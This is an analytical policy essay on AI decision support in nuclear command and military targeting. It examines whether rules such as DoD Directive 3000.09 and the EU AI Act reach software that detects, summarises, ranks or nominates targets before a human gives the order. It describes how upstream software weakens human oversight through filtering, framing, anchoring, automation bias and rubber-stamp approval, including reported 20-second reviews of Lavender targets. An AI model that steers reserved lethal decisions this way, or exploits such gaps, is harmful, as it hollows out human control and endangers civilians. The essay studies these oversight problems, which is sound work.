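# How Far Upstream an AI System Can Sit Before a Prohibited Decision Counts as AI-Influenced

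## What does it mean for AI to sit upstream of a decision?

A reserved decision is one that a rule leaves to a human. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) recount in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a similar promise about military targets in March 2026, telling the media that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage one, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

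Cooper also said that AI tools help troops sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. Both statements can be true, because a leader can make the final choice freely and still base it on signals, facts and options that software picked out. An AI system sits upstream of a decision when it works at an earlier step in the chain leading to the final human choice. Anyone who wants to ban "AI decisions" on nuclear launch or human targets has to say how many of those earlier steps the ban covers.

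### From a heat signature to a launch order

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. These sensors are part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures behind decisions on nuclear use. Computers compare the readings with preset thresholds and automatically raise an alert when, for example, a heat signature is large enough or a trajectory looks ballistic. In US practice, at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Software has therefore filtered out most of what the sensors recorded before any senior officer looks at a screen.

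The next step is to work out whether the launch is a threat. A U.S. Senate report from the Cold War treats this as separate from the previous step, and a case from March 1980 shows why. Sensors detected launches from a site in the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual, but the "fan" of places that one missile might be heading for included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The White House aide William Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attack, and the Pentagon's command centre had convened a Threat Assessment Conference and later ended it. They convened it because of the missile's projected track, which was the result of a calculation.

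If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and senior officers, who present an assessment of the attack and explain the options. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the president can then pick from a book of prepared war plans or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, for an alternative. Missiles from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

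Software is also used at this end of the chain. Saltini and colleagues list programs that show commanders options and their consequences, and others that compose an authenticated launch message once a human has decided to launch. They write that none of these programs makes a launch decision.

Warnings can also set forces in motion before the president hears of them. During a false alarm in 1980, the reserved decision never came up, but the emergency command aircraft near Washington taxied into position for takeoff and its counterpart in the Pacific took off, according to a military account held by the National Security Archive.

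### From a video feed to an air strike

The second chain runs through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest account of the steps in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target, and human analysts review the labels. A user selects a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. According to Defense One (2026), Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage.

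The programme has since added language models to its computer vision. One tool, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. A former technical chief of the programme says such models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, all this once took eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. Those hand-offs were slow, but at each one a person looked at the detection.

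The two chains differ most in how many decisions they involve. The nuclear chain leads to a single order that only the president can give, and no president has given it since 1945. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. A safeguard that is workable for such a rare decision may not be workable at that rate.

### Six roles

Six kinds of work appear in both chains, and readers can judge a rule on AI influence by which of them it covers. The examples below come from these chains, except for Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses the press investigations into Lavender.

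| Role | What the software does | Concrete system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Picks a signal out of the noise: is this a launch? | Missile-warning software that raises an alert when satellite readings pass a threshold |
| Summarising | Condenses a body of material, for example into an intelligence brief | Maven Threads, working on a stack of uploaded reports |
| Assessing | Attaches a judgement to the facts, such as the probability of an attack or that a person is a combatant | Lavender |
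| Generating options | Sets out courses of action | The software that shows nuclear commanders their options and the consequences |
| Recommending | Puts one option ahead of the others | Maven's ranking of assets for a strike |
| Executing | Carries out an order that a person has approved | The software that composes the launch message after a president decides |

One product can fill several of these roles, and Maven fills at least four. The boundaries between roles are also less clear than a table suggests. A system that leaves a line about an unreliable source out of a summary has made an assessment, whether or not anyone designed it to. A list of options sorted by quality is effectively a recommendation.

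The boundary of execution is also unclear. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently with only general human approval given in advance. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use the Patriot to argue that a system's category can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on the machine's intrinsic features. This makes it hard to write a rule based on types of equipment.

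### What "support" and "in the loop" leave open

Nearly all the software in these chains counts as decision-support systems, which inform or advise a human who formally makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun divide this work into describing, predicting and recommending, and note that a system may do one or more of these. These systems need not involve AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and armed forces have used such aids for decades. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has switched it on.

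Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which the software sometimes appears to weaken. They also complain that international debate has long focused on the weapon, at the end of the targeting process, and neglected tools used earlier that may matter more.

"Human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means that a person must approve an action before it can proceed. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that decision-support systems meet this requirement by definition, even when they propose a particular person as a target. Cortino and Murphy use the phrase in a more demanding sense, to mean that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. No legal framework binds nuclear-armed states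 to either version. The United States has objected to the phrase itself, arguing that many weapons already in common use involve very little human interaction.

The two meanings differ in practice. Someone who approves a strike based solely on the software's output is in the loop in the narrow sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls that person a human "rubber stamp" in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.

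### How upstream software shapes a choice

The plainest way an upstream AI system influences a decision is by filtering what the decision-maker sees. A commander cannot weigh a report that never arrives, and software that prioritises targets affects which ones its users see and dwell on, as Blanchard and Bruun observe. Human psychology strengthens this effect. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that "what you see is all there is": people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. Someone looking at a list of targets on a screen has to make an effort to find reasons for removing a name.

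Framing is subtler, and much older than computers. In April 1945 Harry Truman, president for less than two weeks, read a memo on the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Its first sentence presented the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives. Later in the memo, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, takes this wording as support for the view of some historians that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it. Knight-Boyle adds that Truman could have prevented the bombings and chose not to, so he remains responsible despite the framing. Software can frame a question with a single number, such as a probability of attack at the top of a display, because people's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, an effect known as anchoring.

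The president may ask for a plan that is not in the book of strike options, but with under ten minutes to decide, the choice is almost entirely limited to the plans in it. Human planners have traditionally written the book. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to take on part of that work, continuously generating and reordering strike options as new intelligence comes in.

Finally, software can use up the time people have to question its output. In nuclear warning, that time is inherently short because it is limited by the missile's flight time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt the usual argument for AI here, that faster processing gives people more time. A detector with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular launch, it can make mistakes no human observer would make, and its reasoning may be opaque. With a nuclear response at stake, somebody has to check its output, which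 may take up the time the software saved. Their argument is conceptual and includes no timings, but anyone who promises that AI will save time ought to be able to answer it.

In Gaza, according to the cited press accounts, commanders caused the shortage of review time. Automation took the Israeli targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, roughly a 700-fold increase, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Such a check cannot catch a man wrongly marked as a militant, and the same reports put the system's error rate at around 10 percent. The accounts are anonymous, but if they are even roughly right, the human approval step added very little scrutiny.

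Maven's defenders can reply that the software saves analysts time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The commander decides whether the freed hours go into harder thinking or into more targets. Psychologists also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

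These effects also add up along the chain. The ICRC warns that when several support systems feed one process, an error in one can cascade through all the planning that follows.

### Why drafters want a bright line, and why it is hard to place

A bright line is a rule that applies or does not apply on stated facts, without anyone weighing the circumstances, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because someone has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the driver's reasons, usually after the event. Bright lines are easy to apply but crude. They catch harmless cases, miss harmful ones, and encourage people to design around them. Standards fit individual cases better but lead to more argument and delay.

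The law of armed conflict relies heavily on standards, such as the duty to take all feasible precautions in an attack. The ICRC's position on decision support is also a standard: computer outputs may inform a human's legal judgement but must not displace it. This is sensible, but compliance would be very hard to inspect. There is a strong case for a more precise rule for reserved decisions. An officer with minutes to act cannot deliberate over whether the software had too much influence. Courts refine a standard over many cases, but there is no series of nuclear-use cases to learn from. A rival government is also unlikely to trust its adversary to judge in private how much influence was too much.

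The most obvious bright-line rule is that a human, and never a machine, must give the final order. This rule is clear, but it doesn't restrict any of the six roles, because a human still gives the order in each of them. According to the National Security Archive, on 9 November 1979 NORAD reported a Soviet missile attack to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when the warning proved false. Someone had inadvertently fed a test scenario into NORAD's computer. If Brzezinski had made the call, Carter would have had complete authority over the response, but he would have been responding to a simulated attack.

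The other simple line is to forbid any AI influence, which would rule out all six roles. The ban would cover AI that helps tell a warhead from a decoy, AI that checks a satellite's reading against a radar's to weed out false alarms, and the search tool an analyst uses to find last week's report. A president under such a rule might get a later or worse warning. Neither simple line separates one role from another, and any rule that does must depend on what the software contributed, which is much harder to state than who gave the order.

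## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 cover, and what does it leave out?

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department released a new version in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive restricts a single step, the selection of a target, which makes it narrower than the promise to keep a human in the loop that officials sometimes describe. Software may do most of the work before that step, because the directive either expressly permits that work or does not cover it.

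### Who selects the target

The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), has a glossary that classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is a subtype that also selects and engages targets without waiting for an operator, but a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

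Semi-autonomous weapons can still be highly automated. The definition allows software to handle acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, "prioritizing selected targets", timing the shot, and guiding the munition, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The list is open-ended, but identifying and cueing apply to *potential* targets, while prioritizing applies only to targets that someone has already *selected*. The list neither includes nor rules out software that ranks candidates before a person has chosen any of them.

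The definition also covers missiles that find their target only after launch. Crews use tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the intended target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. An operator can therefore count as having selected the target even though the missile locates it.

A lot depends on what "target selection" means. The glossary defines it as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". "Identification" is an awkward word because software in a semi-autonomous weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets. The difference must lie in the words "for engagement". Software may find a tank and label it as one, but a person must mark it for attack. The glossary doesn't specify how much thought that person must give to the decision.

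The directive also awkwardly defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend*. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan describes a weapon that fits both definitions. The Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. Tan concludes that the military reportedly runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of orders could then move the drone into the other category without any change to its hardware. The directive guards against this by barring commanders from using or modifying a weapon in that way without specific approval.

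### Systems "that are not weapon systems"

Paragraph 1.1.b of the directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for upstream AI. The directive does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone. It also does not cover a program that searches the drone's video and proposes targets, unless that program counts as a weapon system.

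The directive doesn't define "weapon system" and refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. One could argue that software that picks the target and matches a munition to it is as much a part of the weapon as the missile's guidance chip. But the directive's examples are seekers, homing munitions and armed platforms, and people tend to read it as being about hardware of that kind. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande complain in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the category is still tied to the drone or munition that delivers the force.

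On that usual reading, whether the directive applies depends more on where the software runs than on what it does. An algorithm that recognises tanks is covered if it runs in a missile's seeker, and the military must then test it against realistic countermeasures and train people to use it. If the same algorithm runs on a server in a command post, the directive requires none of this. Yet an error in the seeker misdirects one missile at a time, while an error on the server can affect every strike planned from its output.

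### A review and no ban

The directive does not ban any weapon. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

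Before development, reviewing officials must verify that the design lets people exercise enough judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or stop and request operator input, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially.

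Four kinds of weapon can skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, if they fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
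- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The Patriot air-defence system appears to fit the second exempt category when it shoots at incoming missiles in auto-fire mode. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people fits none of the four exempt categories, so it needs senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for urgent military need.

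Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon after the 2023 revision. Tan writes that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The directive's text supports only the weaker claim that nobody may develop or field such a weapon without approval or a waiver. It does not show whether anyone has obtained one.

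The directive also does not require a human in the loop. A Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy or glossary. The directive also includes a procedure for approving weapons that can engage targets without a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every engagement.

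The directive does require a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment well before the shot, by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack. The glossary does not define "appropriate", so the requirement is a standard rather than a bright line, in the terms of the previous section. Just Security notes that the US mission to the United Nations described the wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

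The directive also requires weapons that contain AI to be designed and used in line with the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and the plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. So even a weapon that the directive clearly covers has to meet requirements that the department has only partly worked out.

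### The six roles under the directive

The table applies the directive to the six roles, on the assumption that the software is part of a weapon.

| Role | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Software may acquire and track potential targets |
| Summarising | No specific provision |
| Assessing | Software may identify potential targets |
| Generating options | No specific provision |
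| Recommending | Software may cue potential targets to an operator; the text mentions prioritising only for targets already selected |
| Executing | Software may time the shot and guide the munition if an operator selected the target; if the weapon selects it, senior review applies, with the exemptions above |

If the software is separate and does not count as a weapon system, the directive covers none of the six. That would leave out missile-warning computers, a tool that condenses intelligence reports, and most of what the Maven Smart System does. The directive also would not apply to a summary that omits the only report that a barracks has become a school, even though the summary may well determine what the missile hits.

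### Fifty targets and one click

Suppose software searches a day of drone video and nominates 50 targets, each with a label and a location. An officer scrolls through the list and approves all 50 with one click. Missile crews enter the coordinates and fire. Did an operator select the targets?

The software is probably outside the directive, so whether senior review is required depends on the missiles. They are semi-autonomous, and exempt from that review, if an operator selected their targets. The glossary defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which fits the missile crews better than the officer. On a literal reading, the crews may have selected the targets when they entered the coordinates, even though they had no say in what was on the list. It is more natural to say that the officer selected the targets and the crews carried out the order, but the glossary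 does not make that clear.

Even then, "selected" has two possible meanings. The officer selected the targets in the formal sense that they were only candidates until the click, but the software selected them in substance, because it picked these 50 out of everything in the video and the officer changed nothing. The directive's wording fits the formal sense better, because it lets software identify and cue potential targets and leaves the operator only control over the decision. It sets no minimum time per target and does not require the officer to see the underlying video. Its definitions treat a single click approving all 50 targets the same as a check of about 17 minutes that spends 20 seconds on each, the pace that one source reported for Israel's Lavender system.

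The term "specific target group" is more restrictive. The glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, all of which are real-world groups. The 50 nominations may have nothing in common except a high score from the software. This doesn't weaken the officer's case as long as the list is fixed, because each entry is an individual target and the officer doesn't need to call them a group.

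The case is different if the officer approves "every rocket launcher the software finds in this valley before dusk". Under the glossary, a general class or a specific type of target is not a specific target group. The officer has approved a description, and the system decides what matches it. If the system attacks the matches without asking again, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review, unless an exemption applies. The same applies if the software adds a fifty-first launcher after the officer's approval and attacks it.

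The directive comes close to setting a bright line for batch approval by requiring that the list be closed when the person approves it. This rules out open-ended delegation without review, but it doesn't stop an officer from approving a closed list without looking at it.

A closed list can also go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the drones may then hunt down the tanks one by one, and thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. This seems right, because the commander approved an attack on a formation in one place, and the swarm would now have to identify on its own which tanks had belonged to it.

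Other paragraphs of the directive do concern how well people decide. Anyone who authorises the use of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, so clicking to approve without thinking could breach that duty. The weapon's interface must also help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions". But this interface rule applies to weapon systems, so it covers the missile's launch console and not the screen that showed the officer 50 nominations, unless that screen is also part of a weapon system.

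### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that. The updated directive must support AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster, removing "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, and making sure that systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to count either more or less software as a weapon.

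It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline and, if it did, what it changed. Three passages would show whether a newer version reaches further upstream than the 2023 text: the exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems", the definition of target selection, and the definition of a specific target group. A revision could speed up or slow down the senior review considerably without changing any of these passages.

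The first political reaction was about speed. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had the opposite worry and told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later.

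The number of weapons the directive must govern is set to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and aims to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

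Bondar and Mande base their proposal to widen the directive on its existing definition, which depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, not on what it is made of. They argue that software which assigns targets to a fleet of drones and decides when to strike does this, or soon will. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They want the United States to field such software sooner, with proper testing.

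The CSIS definition would not cover the 50 nominations, because an officer approved the list before anyone fired. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is far broader, since a tool that summarises intelligence reports can lead to a kill. CSIS does not choose between the two formulations.

The proposal might matter most for software that leaves target selection to a person. If targeting software counted as a weapon system, a program like Maven could be classed as semi-autonomous. It would still be exempt from senior review, but the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces would apply, including to the screen that showed the officer the list.

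Tan prefers narrower changes. The first is to define how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, which would settle cases like the scattered tanks. Tan also suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to qualify, though the glossary already excludes general classes. The second change is to state where AI agents belong when they combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. This would force the Pentagon to answer the upstream question, but Tan does not propose an answer.

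There is also a case for leaving the scope alone. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies, and he was not especially worried about an update. A practical argument is that the directive exists to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets, and its tests suit missiles better than tools that summarise documents. If every program that contributes to a strike counted as a weapon system, testers would have to spend time on mapping software that they could spend on weapons that fire by themselves.

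Upstream errors don't look like weapon failures. The glossary defines an unintended engagement mainly as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If software labels a school as a barracks and an officer approves the strike, the missile hits the building the officer intended to hit. The weapon has worked correctly, and the error occurred in a step that the directive's testing requirements don't cover.

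Congress could address this without classifying software as a weapon. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as it stood in June 2026, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard upstream to planning, but the standard would still be vague because the bill does not explain what such judgment involves.

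### "Fully autonomous weapons" in the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also restrict how their models are used through their supply contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

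The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous". The phrase could mean every autonomous weapon system as the directive defines it, or only those that no operator supervises. The first meaning includes a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, but the second doesn't, because a person watches the battery even though nobody approves each shot. Two parties could sign a contract containing the phrase and later disagree about whether it covers air defence systems like this one.

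The ambiguity hardly matters for upstream uses. On either reading, the limit as reported lets the military use Claude to detect, summarise, assess, generate options and recommend, provided that a person selects the target. It would not have stopped Claude from nominating the 50 targets. The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording would also allow these uses, as well as the use of Claude in weapons that select their own targets, wherever the law permits such weapons. So on weapons, the two sides disagreed about the last step in the chain. Claude was reportedly already helping to plan strikes through Maven.

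"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it may sound. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite or waive it. If a company relies on the directive to restrain the department, its customer can change that restraint on its own, whereas a specific limit in a contract changes only if both parties agree.

NSPM-11 makes such limits harder to keep. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system the military depends on. A vendor could argue that a restriction on use is only a promise by the customer and gives the vendor no way to shut the system off. That argument would be harder to make if the model were trained to refuse certain tasks. The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies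 may grant exceptions of up to a year.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work, and all of the work on Maven, off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users had tried newer models from OpenAI and xAI and liked them. Anthropic and the department were still in court over the supply-chain designation.

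## When does the EU AI Act say that a system influences a decision?

Directive 3000.09 applies at the selection of a target, so it leaves out most upstream software. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, covers software much further upstream. For certain sensitive decisions, such as who gets a visa or a welfare benefit, it regulates software that materially influences the outcome, even if an official makes the final decision.

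The Act would not apply to a launch order or an air strike. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an air force and a border agency, only the sale to the air force is outside the Act.

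For reserved decisions, the Act is only a drafting model, but it is useful because it puts into legal language how much software may contribute before a human decision counts as influenced by AI.

### Bans and high-risk systems

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which remain legal. The provider of a high-risk system, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts its name on it, must manage its risks, document it, test it and, under Article 14, provide for human oversight.

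A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as the AI in a surgical robot, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including policing, migration, hiring, public benefits and the courts. The influence test applies only to Annex III systems.

These mild consequences make it easier to adopt a broad test. If the test covers a harmless tool by mistake, the provider has to do extra testing and paperwork, but people can keep using the tool. If a treaty used the same wording to ban systems, the same mistake could leave a president without software that weeds out false alarms.

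### The word "solely" in the crime-prediction ban

The ban most relevant to upstream systems is Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit an offence, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or movements. The ban has applied since February 2025.

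"Solely" here refers to the evidence behind the assessment, not how much of the work a machine did. On a plain reading, having a police officer review every prediction does not make the system legal, because the predictions still rest on profiling alone. A system that also draws on other evidence, such as a witness statement, appears to fall outside the ban. The article does not specify how much weight the other evidence must carry, so a developer might try to avoid the ban by adding a token fact.

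The ban has an exception for tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The word "already" means that the facts must come before the software's help. If the same wording applied to targeting, it would forbid a program that marks a man as a militant solely from his phone calls and travel, but allow one that helps an analyst check a case built on footage of the man firing a rocket. Inspectors would need dated records to tell the two uses apart, since an analyst can look for facts after the software has supplied a name.

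Article 5(3) uses "solely" differently, forbidding any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output" of live facial recognition and similar systems that police use in public places. This is a sole-basis rule, meaning it applies only when a decision rests on automated output alone. The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the EU's highest court interpreted in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A sole-basis rule gives weak protection against upstream influence, because almost any second reason takes a decision outside it. For example, an officer who looks at the face on the screen and agrees with the match can claim that their own visual check was a second reason.

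### What counts as material influence

Article 6(3), by contrast, presumes that a system with an Annex III purpose is high-risk, and the provider must show that the system contributes little to decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of how to show this. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

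A provider first checks whether the software is an AI system. The Act's definition requires software to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. An alarm that goes off whenever a reading passes a preset threshold probably doesn't meet this definition. A nuclear rule with the same definition could therefore exclude some missile-warning software regardless of its influence on decisions. It also would not have covered the false alarm of November 1979, which came from a test scenario in an ordinary computer.

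The provider then checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the Annex III list. According to the European Commission, human involvement makes no difference at this step because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use that oversight to avoid the classification. Under the Act, a person who clicks "approve" is one of the safeguards and the software stays in scope, whereas adding that person would take the software out of scope under a rule that a human must give the final order.

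A listed system can avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (European Commission, *Article 6*). Under *Recital 53* of the Act's preamble, such a system is one that does not affect "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

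The word "substance" excludes software that only makes work faster or tidier. "Thereby" is harder to interpret, because one could argue that software has no influence when it recommends refusing a visa that the official would have refused anyway. But providers must classify a system before anyone uses it, when there are no individual decisions to examine, so the test must concern the likely effect of that kind of output.

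In practice, providers don't have to measure that effect. Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, as long as the software does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
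- a preparatory task, which comes before an assessment and has very little effect on it, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

The Commission treats this list of four conditions as exhaustive. A system that meets one of them may be exempt even if some risk remains, and its risk is not assessed separately. The Commission also says that providers must read the exemptions narrowly and in light of the material-influence test. Recital 53, however, introduces the conditions with the words "could include", which suggests that they are examples. The provider of a harmless system that meets none of them could cite that wording in court to argue for an exemption.

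The Act's test thus depends on the task a system performs, which is easier to establish than how much the system influences a decision. This makes the test closer to a bright-line rule than the phrase "material influence" suggests.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise fit one of the four exemptions. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, which would normally fit the exemption for detecting patterns. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption. Software that rates the risk of a shipping container from its contents and route is not profiling, because it does not evaluate a person. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling either, since it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

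A similar clause in a rule on targeting would cover a system that rates individuals, such as Lavender, however carefully officers reviewed its output. It would cover little in the nuclear chain, where the software mostly evaluates missiles and sensor readings. A drafter would need a separate clause for the nuclear chain, perhaps one covering any system that estimates whether an attack is under way.

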